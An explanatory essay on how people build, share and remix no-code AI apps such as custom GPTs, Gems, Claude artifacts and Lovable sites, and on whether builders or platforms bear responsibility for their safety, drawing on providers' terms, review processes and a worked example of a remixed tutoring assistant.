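# Who is responsible for safety when people build and remix AI apps without code

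## How people build, share and remix AI apps without code

A no-code AI app is software that someone makes by describing it in ordinary language, or by filling in a few settings, instead of writing a program. In some apps, an AI model responds to people while they use the app, as in a study aid that sets questions and comments on the answers. In others, the model writes the code for a website or a small tool and is not used after that. An app may serve only its maker and a few friends, or it may reach thousands of strangers. On many services, those strangers can copy the app and change it, which is called remixing.

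Four parties take part. The *lab* trains the model, as OpenAI does with the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Google with Gemini, and Anthropic with Claude. The *platform* is the service where people build, host or list the app. The *builder* is the person or organisation that makes the app or remixes someone else's, and the *end user* is whoever uses the result. Some companies are both lab and platform. OpenAI, for example, trains its models and also runs ChatGPT, where people build assistants for one another. Even someone who copies a stranger's app and changes one sentence becomes the builder of a new app.

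What each party can see and control depends on the route the builder took, and there are three main ones.

### Configured assistants: custom GPTs and Gems

A configured assistant is a lab's own chatbot with some additions, but the model stays the same. The builder writes instructions, and the product sends them to the model ahead of whatever the end user types.

OpenAI's version is the custom GPT. According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the builder opens an editor and either describes the assistant in conversation or fills in its parts directly. The instructions set its behaviour, tone, goals and limits. The builder can also upload files for it to consult, suggest opening questions, and switch on tools such as web search or image generation. A custom GPT can use outside services that the end user has connected, or call ones that the builder specifies through "actions". The builder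 tests the GPT in a preview window, saves it and, where the account allows, shares it with named people, by link, or in the GPT Store, OpenAI's public catalogue.

Several details on that help page affect who can keep such an assistant safe. Builders cannot read people's conversations with their GPTs, so a teacher who makes a revision assistant cannot tell if a pupil has started telling it about self-harm. When OpenAI withdraws a model, it moves the GPTs that ran on it to a similar current one, so a GPT that its builder tested carefully in March may be running on a different model in October. OpenAI also states that it does not audit or control what outside services do with the data a GPT sends them.

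Organisations get more control than individuals do. In the workspaces OpenAI sells to companies and universities, administrators can block GPTs from outside the organisation or allow only those they have approved, and they can restrict actions to a list of web domains, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*. The organisation can also access conversations with GPTs through a compliance system, so a college that gives its students these accounts can investigate a complaint that a lone builder could not.

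Google's counterpart is the Gem, a customised version of Gemini. *Introducing Gems sharing in the Gemini app, including admin controls* (2025) announced that people could share Gems inside and outside their organisation, with the same technology used to share files in Google Drive. Anyone who receives a shared Gem can use it, edit it or make a copy.

### Apps that run on the end user's own account: Claude artifacts

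Anthropic uses "artifact" to mean something Claude makes for a person to show to others, such as a document, slide deck, dashboard or small interactive tool. Some artifacts also call Claude while they run, which makes them AI apps in the full sense.

The builder describes the app, Claude writes the code, and the app runs on Anthropic's computers. Anyone who opens the app signs in with their own Claude account, and their requests count against their own plan. Anthropic launched this in *Build and share AI-powered apps with Claude* (2025) as a way to share apps that costs the builder nothing, and told users that they could see, copy and customise any artifact.

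Under this arrangement, Anthropic treats each end user as a separate customer, whose account it can monitor, limit or close. But because the builder of an artifact isn't billed for each request, they lose a crude but useful way to notice that an app has spread far beyond the people it was meant for.

An artifact also differs from a configured assistant because it is a program. Its code determines what appears on the screen, what text goes to Claude and what happens to the reply. In 2025 artifacts could not store data between sessions or call outside services. According to Anthropic's late 2026 help page, *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, on paid plans an artifact can now save up to 20 megabytes of text, and it can read from and write to services such as Slack and Google Calendar once the end user has approved the connection. The builder chooses which data stays private to each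 person and which data everyone who opens the app can see, so someone who has never written code may be making privacy decisions for strangers. Anthropic advises people to check which kind of storage an artifact uses before they enter anything sensitive.

Anthropic changed the system on 16 September 2026. It calls artifacts made in a chat before that date "legacy" artifacts and applies different sharing rules to them.

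### Generated apps: Lovable, Replit and Base44

The third route is to use an app builder outside the lab's own product, such as Lovable, Replit or Base44. These services turn a plain-language request into a working website or program. For example, someone might ask for a booking page for a dog-grooming business. The service passes the request to an AI model, often one that it rents from a lab, and the model writes the code. The person previews the result, asks for changes in plain language, and presses a button to publish. The service usually hosts the result too, and can add a database, a sign-in page or payments.

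A model always takes part in writing a generated app, but the app may or may not use AI once it is running. If it doesn't, as with an ordinary booking page, the training a lab gave its model has no further effect on what the app does.

If the finished app calls a model, it does so through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes a key that identifies the account to bill, normally the builder's or the platform's. OpenAI directs people who want an assistant on their own website to the API, because custom GPTs work only inside ChatGPT. Visitors to such a site may have no account with the lab and may not know whose model they are using.

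### What a remix copies and what it leaves behind

A remix copies the material built around the model, not the model itself. The original app and its copy both send requests to a model on the lab's servers, much as two websites can use the same payment company. How easily builders can pass on that material depends on how they share the app.

Copying is a standard feature of shared Gems but takes more effort with a custom GPT. In a managed workspace, the owner can let a colleague chat with the GPT, view its settings or edit it, and a colleague who can view the settings can paste the instructions into their own GPT. Anthropic's instructions for remixing a published legacy artifact are to click "Copy", start a new chat, paste in the code and describe the changes. In its example, the new owner of a quiz game wants a timer and questions about movies. People also share generated apps as code, usually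 without the secret keys, so a remixer has to connect their own account before the copy can call a model.

A remixed copy is separate from the original. Anthropic makes this point to reassure remixers that they cannot damage the original, but it also means that a builder who discovers a dangerous mistake can correct only their own version. Unpublishing a legacy artifact disables its public link and deletes its stored data, but does not affect code that somebody has already pasted into another chat.

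A remix also does not carry over what the first builder knew but did not write down, such as which questions they tried in testing, why the instructions contain an odd-looking sentence, and who they expected to use the app. The remixer takes a risk as well. Anthropic tells people to copy only from those they trust and to treat an artifact like a file from an unknown sender. This advice is sensible, but someone who cannot read code can do little to follow it beyond guessing whether the sender is trustworthy.

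### The layers of protection

Several protections guard against harmful results, and different parties maintain them. The lab builds *model-level safeguards* into the model during training, for instance by teaching it to refuse requests for help with a weapon. These safeguards are present in every app that uses the model. The lab also runs filters outside the model that scan requests and replies, and it monitors accounts for signs of abuse. *Product-level safeguards* belong to one product, such as the age checks or crisis messages in a chat app. *Store review* is a platform's check of an app before or after listing it. The builder's own instructions may also tell the app to stick to its subject or refer a distressed person to a helpline.

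| Layer | Configured assistant (custom GPT, Gem) | Artifact that calls Claude | Generated app on its own website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Affects every reply | Affects every reply | Affects the writing of the code; affects replies only if the finished app calls a model, and then the builder's choice of model decides which training applies |
| Lab's filters and account monitoring | Attach to the end user's account | Attach to the end user's account | Attach to the account behind the API key, usually the builder's or the platform's |
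| Product-level safeguards | Those of ChatGPT or the Gemini app | Sign-in and permission prompts; the app draws its own screen, so warnings from the Claude chat window need not appear there | Only those that the builder or the platform adds |
| Store review | Applies to a listing in a catalogue such as the GPT Store, and not to a Gem that people pass to one another | No store; the builder of a legacy artifact clicks "Publish" and sends the link | None on the open web, though the hosting platform may run checks |
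| Builder's instructions | Apply as written until a remixer changes them | Sit in the code, where a remixer can change them | Sit in the code, if the app calls a model at all |

A Gem that someone copies inside Gemini uses the same trained model and Google filters as the original, and the remixer can remove only what the previous builder wrote. An independent website loses the chat product's protections but keeps those in the model. People often claim that a remixed app inherits a model's abilities but not its safeguards, which is closer to the truth for the website than for the Gem. The table shows only which layers are present. Experiments are needed to test how well a trained refusal holds when a builder's instructions conflict with it.

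### A worked example: the revision tutor

In a hypothetical example, a history teacher makes a Gem to help 16-year-olds revise. The instructions tell it to ask one question at a time, keep to the syllabus, be encouraging, and never write an essay for a pupil. They also tell it to stop the quiz and suggest the school counsellor if a pupil seems distressed. The teacher uploads the syllabus and some past papers, then shares the Gem with the class. Google is both lab and platform here, the teacher is the builder, and the pupils are the end users.

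One pupil passes the tutor to a cousin at university, who likes its patient manner and makes a copy. The cousin deletes the syllabus, calls the assistant Sam, and rewrites it as a companion for lonely teenagers that is always glad to hear from them. The cousin also deletes the line about the counsellor because it kept breaking the mood. The model, Google's filters and the product-level safeguards in Gemini are unchanged, but the builder's layer has lost its only sentence about a child in distress just as the app begins to attract such children. The teacher may never hear of the change, and the cousin may not have thought of it as a safety decision.

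Next, a small tutoring agency finds Sam and wants a version that marks practice essays in a friendly voice. It makes a copy, uploads a mark scheme and asks for a score out of 25. Later, the agency also uses the tool to mark mock exams that a school relies on to predict grades. The copy still has Sam's instruction to make people feel good about themselves, and the marks drift upwards, more for some styles of writing than for others. The model-level safeguards do almost nothing here, because no lab trains its model to refuse to mark an essay. The product-level safeguards are no better suited to the problem, because they apply to the signed-in user, an adult employee of the agency, while the person at risk is a pupil who may never open the app.

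Finally, the agency decides to build its own website. It pastes the instructions into Lovable, asks for a page where pupils can upload essays, and connects the page to a model through an API. Pupils no longer need a Google account, but they also lose the protections of the Gemini app. The site will have an age check, crisis message or complaints route only if the agency asks for one or Lovable supplies it. The model's training still affects every reply, and the lab can still filter and monitor the traffic. But the lab now has one customer instead of hundreds. It can cut off the agency's API key, which would stop the marking for everyone, but it would find it much harder to single out one vulnerable 15-year-old among the pupils.

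The roles have also changed. Lovable is now the platform, the lab is whichever company's model the agency picked, and three people or organisations have in turn been the builder. Some of the teacher's original sentences may still be in the instructions. If the tutor had begun as a custom GPT, the cousin would have had to get the instructions and paste them across, or copy code if it had been a legacy artifact. The later steps would have been much the same.

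### How things stand on 6 December 2026

Labs are replacing the products on the first route. People with personal ChatGPT accounts, free or paid, can no longer create or publish custom GPTs. This restriction was in place by 18 August, when a post on OpenAI's forum, *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted it from the company's help pages. OpenAI also plans to retire existing custom GPTs and move their makers to plugins, which bundle instructions, reference files and connected apps. Google is replacing Gems with skills. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, a trade guide from Comms With AI that its author last checked on 4 December, explains that a skill is a file of instructions the assistant loads when a task calls for it.

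The dates differ by type of account, and they have moved. Around the start of November, OpenAI's help pages gave 11 February 2027 for customers with an approved extension and for workspaces under FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services). The trade guide now gives 28 February. Google's timetable has also caused confusion. *Google is officially killing Gemini Gems* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that a banner in the Gemini app said Google would start migrating Gems on 17 November. Two days later, *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills* (McNeal, 2026) set out a fuller schedule, in which Gems would merely move to the settings panel on that day. Google now has a help page for administrators, *About the transition from Gems to skills*, which describes its 2027 dates as the earliest possible, according to the trade guide.

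| Product and account | Position on 6 December 2026 | Retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPTs, personal accounts | No new ones; existing ones still run | Standard date 11 December 2026, subject to the notice on the account |
| Custom GPTs, Business and Edu workspaces | Creation depends on workspace settings and permissions | Standard date 11 December 2026, subject to the notice on the workspace |
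| Custom GPTs, affected Enterprise workspaces | No new ones since 26 October | 11 December 2026 |
| Custom GPTs, FedRAMP workspaces and approved extensions | FedRAMP workspaces exempt from the October cutoff on new GPTs | 28 February 2027, according to Comms With AI |
| Gems, business and enterprise | Still work, from the settings panel | No sooner than 1 March 2027 |
| Gems, education | Still work, from the settings panel | No sooner than 1 June 2027 |
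| Gems, personal accounts | Still work, from the settings panel | No date in the schedule that McNeal reported |

According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, people who can open a public GPT may not have access to the plugin that replaces it, and the timetable depends on the workspace where the GPT was made, not on the end user's plan. Google will automatically convert any remaining business and education Gems into draft skills. Skills also make it harder to tell who built what, because people can combine several in one request. McNeal's example combines a newsletter skill with a brand-guidelines skill. If two strangers wrote those skills and the combination goes wrong, neither is obviously the builder of what failed.

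Anthropic still offers artifacts but has restricted sharing for those that use Claude. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, a builder cannot make a new artifact that uses Claude available to anyone with the link. A builder can invite outsiders by email, but the parts that use Claude do not work for them. Someone on a personal plan can therefore no longer give strangers a new app with working Claude features, although members of a company or team workspace can still share one with colleagues. The general help page on artifacts still describes sharing as free whether an app helps ten people or 10,000, which seems to conflict with the newer rules.

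Legacy artifacts are the exception. Their owners can still publish them, and anyone can open the link without an account, though they must sign up to use the features that rely on Claude. People on personal plans can also still copy the code. If they paste it into a new chat, the result would presumably count as a new artifact. If so, a stranger can still remix an old Claude-powered app for their own use but cannot publish the remix through Anthropic.

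On 29 September 2026, OpenAI set out to reposition ChatGPT as an app store for AI, with companies such as Adobe offering their software inside the chatbot, according to CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026). dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Moves ChatGPT Toward An Alternative To The Traditional App Store* (2026) reports that people can find, start and use programs without leaving the conversation. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків*, adds that the company counts 1.2 billion weekly users, that plugins can now have interactive panels, and that ChatGPT will suggest apps when one seems to fit the task. This means the platform recommends apps as well as hosting them.

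The same announcements included a way for people to sign in to outside apps with their ChatGPT identity and use their existing AI allowance there. This resembles how Claude artifacts work, but it extends to software that OpenAI neither built nor hosts. If the tutoring agency's website adopted it, pupils would use the site through their own ChatGPT accounts, and OpenAI could again monitor individual accounts.

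## The case that the builder is responsible

The main argument for holding the builder responsible is that the builder knows more about the app than the lab does. The builder decides what the app is for, who should use it and what to promise them, and a lab can seldom work these things out from the requests its model receives. When the tutoring agency asks a model to score an essay out of 25, the request looks the same whether a pupil is practising or a school will use the mark to predict a grade, and only the agency knows which it is. Likewise, only the cousin knew that Sam was for lonely teenagers, so only the cousin could see that the line about the school counsellor now mattered more than it had in the history class.

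Anthropic argues in its *Child safety guidance for developers* that people who build on Claude are in the best position to deal with their product's risks, because they control its design, its user base and the content that flows through it.

The builder also takes the step that creates the risk. A lab's model becomes a companion for a particular 15-year-old only after somebody builds the companion and sends out the link. The builder can decide not to send it, or can send it only to adults. If builders were not responsible for the results, they would have less reason to do the tedious work of testing how Sam replies to an unhappy child. To prevent the agency's mistake inside the model, a lab would have to stop the model from marking essays for everyone, including the pupil practising on Sunday.

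### How contracts put this view into effect

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the builder of a custom GPT "solely responsible" for its instructions, settings and outside connections, and for any output based on them. OpenAI uses the same phrase for ChatGPT Sites, a feature for making and publishing websites inside ChatGPT. The *ChatGPT Sites Terms* (2026) make the builder responsible for the site, its visitors and whatever those visitors post. Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026) hold users responsible for their apps and for checking all AI output. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) require anyone who connects an app to Gemini to work out which safety settings the app needs.

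Both of OpenAI's clauses contain the qualification "as between you and OpenAI". A contract can allocate a loss between its parties, but it cannot take away the rights of a pupil who never agreed to it. A statute may also place duties on a lab or platform regardless of the contract.

Each company splits its detailed rules across several documents. The forbidden uses are in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Lovable's *Platform Rules* (2026). The clauses about money are in Lovable's terms of service, Google's general API terms (2021) and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover personal accounts outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

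| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Forbids sexual violence, non-consensual intimate content and anything that sexualises minors | Forbids all sexually explicit content, including erotic chat | Forbids content made for pornography or sexual gratification | Forbids explicit acts; permits AI companions that follow the other rules |
| Telling users they face an AI | Forbids passing off AI output as human | Requires consumer chatbots to disclose it | Forbids deceptive claims that a human alone made the content | Forbids passing off AI output as human where this could harm or deceive |
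| Human review | Requires a licensed professional's involvement in tailored advice that needs a licence, and human review of high-stakes automated actions | Requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations | Requires human supervision of automated decisions that damage people's rights in high-risk fields; forbids medical advice through the Gemini API | Requires "appropriate review" in sensitive fields such as medicine, law and finance |
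| Apps for under-18s | Forbids harmful content and roleplay; ChatGPT Sites must not target under-13s | Requires extra safeguards | Forbids them through the Gemini API | Forbids harm to children; has no separate rule for apps that serve them |
| Indemnity from the builder | Businesses and organisations; also anyone who makes a ChatGPT Site | None in the Usage Policy | Businesses | Every user |
| Cap on the company's own liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None in the Usage Policy | Six months' fees | 12 months' fees |

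All four companies forbid builders to promote self-harm, exploit children, harass people or run scams. Under these written rules, a builder who intends harm therefore gains little by switching provider. The differences between the companies' rules matter more to builders who mean well.

Disclosure is one example. A builder could give Sam a human name and a photograph and never disclose that it is software. OpenAI, Google and Lovable forbid various kinds of deception, but a builder might argue that silence is not deception. Anthropic rules out that argument by requiring consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, either in the interface or at the start of each session.

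An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and losses. If a parent sued Lovable over Sam, Lovable could make the cousin cover its costs and losses where the claim arose from, for example, a breach of the law or of the AI provider's terms. Google requires an indemnity only from businesses, but it extends to misuse by their end users. OpenAI once required one from everyone, including for products they built with its services, as TechRadar's *Your brilliant ChatGPT idea could leave you with an eye-watering legal bill* warned. OpenAI's current Terms of Use require one only from businesses and organisations, but its terms for ChatGPT Sites have no such limit. The cousin would therefore owe OpenAI an indemnity if Sam were a ChatGPT Site, but not if Sam were a custom GPT on a personal account.

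OpenAI, Lovable and Google cap what a builder can recover from them, but not what a builder may owe them under an indemnity. A builder who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or Lovable and $120 from Google. A builder on a free plan could recover at most $100 from OpenAI and nothing from the other two. The law may override these limits in some places.

### Anthropic's qualified person

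Anthropic has the most detailed rules on high-stakes advice. They cover eleven areas, including law, medicine, finance, housing, employment and education. If a builder uses Claude to produce a recommendation about an individual in one of these areas, a qualified person must review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, any licence the law requires for the work, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for the recommendation's accuracy. The person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, must be told that AI helped produce it.

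Because the review has to come before delivery, this rule excludes the most obvious design for an advice chatbot, which is an app that answers within seconds. A builder who has no professional to review the output has to keep the app within Anthropic's exclusions. These include general information that does not address the individual's own circumstances, wellness content on matters such as sleep and stress, and explanations of a decision that a qualified person has already given. Where the law allows, some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, can also go ahead without review.

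Whether the marking tool needs human review can depend on facts outside the software, such as how the marks are used. Anthropic's education rule covers the grading of an exam that determines admission, graduation or certification, unless it is multiple choice. The rule doesn't cover a practice essay. It is less clear whether it covers a mock exam that a school uses to predict grades, since the mark may influence a university's decision without settling it. OpenAI's broader rule calls for human review when automation materially affects a person's interests in areas such as education, which would probably cover the mock exam. The agency could satisfy either company's rule by paying a teacher to check the marks, although that would remove much of the saving that made the tool attractive.

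Anthropic has additional guidelines that apply even to uses that aren't high-risk. One is the disclosure rule for consumer chatbots, which a builder can follow without naming Claude or Anthropic. Another makes builders responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems. Builders who want their software listed in Anthropic's directories must also make sure it complies with a separate Software Directory Policy.

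### The clauses applied to the teenage companion

Whether Sam is allowed depends heavily on which company's model and product the cousin uses. Google forbids using the Gemini API in any app that is directed at under-18s or likely to be used by them. The cousin therefore could not offer Sam to teenagers on a website that runs on that API, and the agency could not offer its essay page to pupils that way either. In *Will there be relaxation of Age requirement of Gemini api?*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, Mochio asked about making study apps for pupils aged 14 to 18, and the reply cited the same age limit. The restriction covers Google's developer services but not Gems inside the Gemini app, so it does not apply to the teacher's original tutor.

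Anthropic limits its own consumer products to adults, so a Claude artifact could not properly reach Sam's audience, but it lets organisations serve minors through its API. Its guidelines for these organisations list age verification, content filtering, monitoring and advice for young users. Anthropic says it may also supply a child-safety prompt, and it plans periodic audits. The Usage Policy makes compliance with the guidelines mandatory, but the guidelines mostly use "should" and describe Anthropic asking an organisation to adopt the measures after a high rate of violations, so it is not entirely clear how binding they are.

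Sam would also come close to triggering the qualified-person rule. Anthropic counts assessing or treating a mental health condition as medical advice. Sam could explain why poor sleep makes people miserable. But if a girl described her last three weeks and Sam told her that she sounded depressed and what to do about it, a qualified person should have reviewed that reply before she saw it. A single message can be enough for the rule to apply, and the builder isn't present when it is sent.

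OpenAI's usage policies do not ban companions for teenagers outright, but they forbid sexual or violent roleplay with minors, promoting unhealthy dieting to them, and any use that exploits people's vulnerabilities. That last rule might apply to a companion that tries to keep a lonely child talking. OpenAI also publishes ready-made safety policies that developers can use as prompts, including one on romantic or violent roleplay. It presents them as a starting point, not a guarantee of teenagers' safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

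Lovable explicitly allows AI companion sites that follow its other rules, and it does not require them to check ages. However, builders must obey the terms of whichever AI provider they use. If the cousin connected Sam to the Gemini API, the site could follow all of Lovable's content rules and still break Google's age rule, and the cousin would have promised to cover Lovable's losses from that breach.

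None of these documents explicitly tells a builder to keep a sentence like the one about the counsellor. Anthropic's call for ways to "identify and address potential issues" comes closest. The cousin could therefore delete the tutor's most important safety measure without clearly breaking a rule.

### What a builder cannot see, check or pay for

A lab can learn an app's purpose by asking the developer, as OpenAI used to do, so the builder is not necessarily the only one who knows it. According to the change log in OpenAI's usage policies, in October 2022 the company stopped making developers wait for approval after they submitted an app for review. In November it stopped requiring them to register their apps and turned to automated and manual monitoring instead. A registration form would not have revealed everything about Sam, but it would collect answers like "companion for lonely teenagers."

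The argument also depends on builders knowing more than they do. People who make custom GPTs are responsible for output in conversations that OpenAI does not let them read. OpenAI has good reason to restrict access, since few parents would want a stranger reading what their child tells an AI companion. But the restriction means that OpenAI can monitor those conversations for harm and the builder cannot.

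Other routes let the builder see more of what users do. In *Understanding responsibilities for your ChatGPT Sites*, OpenAI asks builders to monitor and moderate what visitors post, and anyone with editing rights can inspect a site's database. The owner of an independent website can also record conversations, if they think to ask the app-building tool for that feature and have a lawful basis for keeping the records.

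Builders may also lack the skill to make an app safe. A guide to using Lovable responsibly from freeCodeCamp, which teaches programming, sets out what a careful beginner should check before sharing an app. Some checks take more patience than training, such as logging in as an ordinary user and changing the identifier in a web address to see whether someone else's records appear. Others are harder, such as confirming that the server rejects forbidden requests and that the app isn't merely hiding the button. The guide suggests asking Lovable to review its own work, but warns that the AI's explanations do not prove that the code is safe. For serious applications it recommends an experienced developer or security professional, whom a student making a companion app in an evening is unlikely to hire. Google describes the Gemini API as a service for professional or business purposes, and much of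 the language in these contracts suits a company with an engineer and a lawyer better than it suits an amateur.

A hobbyist also usually cannot pay for serious harm. Indemnities do not help the injured person, because they protect the lab or platform. If the cousin has no money, a family with a good claim against the cousin may recover nothing, and the company will recover little of its own losses. OpenAI opens ChatGPT Sites to builders from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union, as long as they have the legal capacity to accept the terms. Many legal systems limit the contracts that can bind a child, so the indemnity may be unenforceable against young builders, who are the least able to pay.

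When people remix an app, knowledge of how it works is split among several of them. OpenAI treats whatever somebody includes with a GPT as that person's own content, whoever first wrote it. A remixer who pastes in a stranger's instructions is therefore responsible for all of them. This is reasonable when the instructions are easy to see, as in a copied Gem. But if the copy is a program, the instructions may be in a file that the remixer has never opened. The remixer can ask for a friendlier tone or a new colour scheme and publish the result without seeing them.

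### Does ignorance excuse someone who publishes to strangers?

Defenders of builder responsibility can reply that nobody has to publish. Someone who does not know whether their wiring is safe should not install it in other people's kitchens, even if the tools were easy to use. Anthropic takes a similar position on child safety, where a developer's obligations apply regardless of the platform's size. OpenAI tells the makers of ChatGPT Sites to test a private version before they share it. Someone who cannot check an app can keep it private, or choose a subject where a wrong answer does no harm.

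This reply is convincing about anything a builder could find out without technical skill. The cousin did not need to read code to foresee that some lonely teenagers would be in distress, or to try a few sad messages on Sam before sharing it. A remixer can ask the AI to show the instructions in a copied app. Age limits are in the terms the builder accepted, although few people read those.

The reply is weaker on faults that only a programmer would recognise, though it still supports a narrower duty not to collect sensitive information through an app that nobody competent has examined. The reply fails where the platform controls what the builder can know. Even the most careful builder of a custom GPT cannot read a conversation that OpenAI keeps from them, or test a replacement model before OpenAI has chosen it.

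The agency has fewer excuses than the cousin because it sells tuition, can call on people who can mark essays, and knew that a school would rely on the results. Before the first mock exam, it could have compared 20 of the tool's marks with a teacher's, which would probably have exposed the upward drift.

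## The case that the platform is responsible

The teacher who wrote the revision tutor has no power over Sam, the companion that the cousin made from it, but the platform does. It hosts or lists Sam, decides where the app appears in search results and whether to recommend it, and can remove it for everyone within minutes. It can also choose to examine the app before any stranger opens it.

A platform can also notice patterns that a single builder cannot. A parent's complaint about a companion may look like an isolated case, but after three complaints about similar companions, the platform has reason to look for a fourth. The platform also usually earns money from apps through subscriptions, fees or advertising, and a harmful app can bring in as much as a safe one. If the platform doesn't have to pay for any of the harm, it has little financial reason to look for it. Unlike the cousin, the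 platform can probably also afford to compensate people who are harmed.

The case is stronger still when a platform promotes an app that someone else built. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found dozens of "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs, in Apple's App Store. In April it reported that the store's search suggestions and advertisements were steering people towards such apps, according to *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026).

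Apple already applies this principle to other companies. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, a company whose iPhone app offers mini apps, chatbots or plug-ins is responsible for all of them, even though they are not part of the app's own code. The company must filter objectionable material, let people report it, and use age limits to keep younger users away from anything above the app's rating. *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software* (Sifaoui, 2025) reports that Apple kept this position when it revised its rules in November 2025. The rule's wording seems to make OpenAI answerable to Apple for any custom GPT opened in the ChatGPT iPhone app, even though OpenAI's own terms make the builder "solely responsible" for it.

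### How OpenAI reviews a plugin

OpenAI's plugin directory shows what a platform can choose to check. It began as an app directory, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in December 2025, with a review before listing (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). A plugin can contain skills, which are written instructions, or a connection to a server that the builder runs, or both. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for linking AI models to outside services.

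OpenAI verifies the identity of the individual or business submitting a plugin and rejects any plugin submitted under an unverified name, according to its *Remote MCP server review requirements*. The builder must also publish contact details for support, so a worried parent would know whom to write to.

Next, the builder uploads the plugin as a package. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes automated checks on the listing and on any skills, and the scan of the skills must finish before the builder can submit them. If the plugin has a server, the builder proves control of its web domain, and OpenAI collects a list of the server's "tools", the actions it can perform for ChatGPT. Each tool has labels for whether it only reads information, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches the open internet. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require the labels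 and descriptions to match what the tool does, so a builder may not label a tool that deletes files as read-only. ChatGPT's safeguards use these labels.

The guidelines also require a published privacy policy that states what data the plugin collects, why, who receives it and how long it is kept. Plugins may not collect card details, protected health information, government identity numbers or passwords. They must suit a general audience, including people aged 13 to 17, and may not target children under 13. OpenAI plans to allow adult-only plugins once it has suitable age checks. It therefore expects teenagers to use the plugins it lists, whereas Google tells builders to keep teenagers away from apps that run on the Gemini API.

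If the plugin has a server, the builder also supplies a video, five test cases the plugin should handle and three it should refuse or redirect. If users must sign in, the builder adds a test account. In OpenAI's example, a note-taking plugin should not transfer $100, delete all the user's notes or open notes from a workspace the user cannot access. The builder then confirms that the plugin follows OpenAI's policies and sends it to the review team. OpenAI says only that it "may" run automated scans or manual reviews, so a builder can't assume that a person will try every plugin.

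Once OpenAI approves the plugin, the builder decides when to publish it. People can find it by searching for its name or following a link, but it appears on the directory's main pages only if OpenAI selects it.

The checks differ according to what the plugin contains:

| | Skills only | Connected to the builder's server |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks before submission | The listing and the skills | The listing, any skills and the server's tools |
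| Test cases from the builder | None | Five that should work and three that should not |
| What OpenAI holds | The whole package | The package and descriptions of the tools, but no copy of the server |
| Changes after approval | New skills need a new package and another review | OpenAI checks new tool descriptions, but changes to the tools' answers take effect immediately |

People who don't write code will mostly make plugins that contain only skills, because a skill can be written in ordinary language and a server usually can't. OpenAI stores everything in such a plugin, so nobody can quietly rewrite it after approval. But OpenAI doesn't ask the builder to demonstrate how the plugin behaves.

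### Looser rules elsewhere

*GPT in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) urged OpenAI to inspect every GPT before making it public and to check who its builder was. OpenAI asked for less when it launched the GPT Store that January. According to Hou, Zhao and Wang (2024) in *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores*, a GPT needed its own privacy policy only if it used an outside service. They obtained details of such connections for 5,498 of the 182,697 GPTs they checked, so most builders probably did not need a policy.

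OpenAI banned GPTs meant for romantic relationships, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found several by searching the store for "girlfriend". One invited people to share their "darkest secrets". OpenAI could have found these GPTs with the same search, so the difficulty of judging private conversations does not explain why they were in the store.

Other stores' guidelines for builders varied widely in 2024. Hou and colleagues found usage guidelines at Poe, which offers many companies' chatbots. Character.AI, where people make and talk to fictional characters, had guidelines that they called simplistic. They found none at Coze or Cici, and creating an app on Cici required only a name and a description.

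Anthropic has separate submission processes for connectors and for plugins to Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI tells builders porting a Claude plugin that Anthropic's approval does not transfer and that they must go through OpenAI's own review. Google has no equivalent step for Gems that people share. Lovable has content rules, but its builders publish a site by pressing a button, without the identity check and test cases that OpenAI requires for a plugin with a server. Yet Lovable may host the whole app, including its database, so it could inspect much more of the app than OpenAI can of a plugin that runs on someone else's server.

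### How Apple treated apps that make other apps

Apple has been stricter with apps that people use to build other apps. Its rule 2.5.2 forbids iPhone apps from downloading or running code that changes what they or other apps do, with a narrow exception for teaching programming. This is a problem for "vibe coding" apps such as Replit, because they produce new code each time someone uses them and then show it running.

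In March 2026, MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) reported that Apple was refusing updates to Replit and Vibecode unless the apps changed. Apple had been blocking updates to a third app, Anything, since December. Anything's makers offered to show the generated apps in a web browser instead, but Apple rejected this and removed Anything from the store on 26 March, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Anything returned on 3 April, but AppleInsider reported that Apple soon removed it again. Its makers then accused Apple of using outdated rules to shut out a new generation of app creators, according to 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*.

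Replit fared better, and Apple approved an update to its app in May. The Decoder's *Apple reportedly blocks vibe-coding apps from publishing updates* described possible compromises in which Replit would open previews in an outside browser and Vibecode would stop making apps for Apple devices. According to AppleInsider, the underlying difficulty is that Apple designed its review for fixed apps that it could approve before anyone used them.

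These actions protected Apple's review process more than they protected people from harmful apps. People could still make an app with AI on a computer and submit it in the usual way. Moving a preview from Replit's app to a browser would not make the generated app safer. The Decoder also described the blocks as a move against potential competitors.

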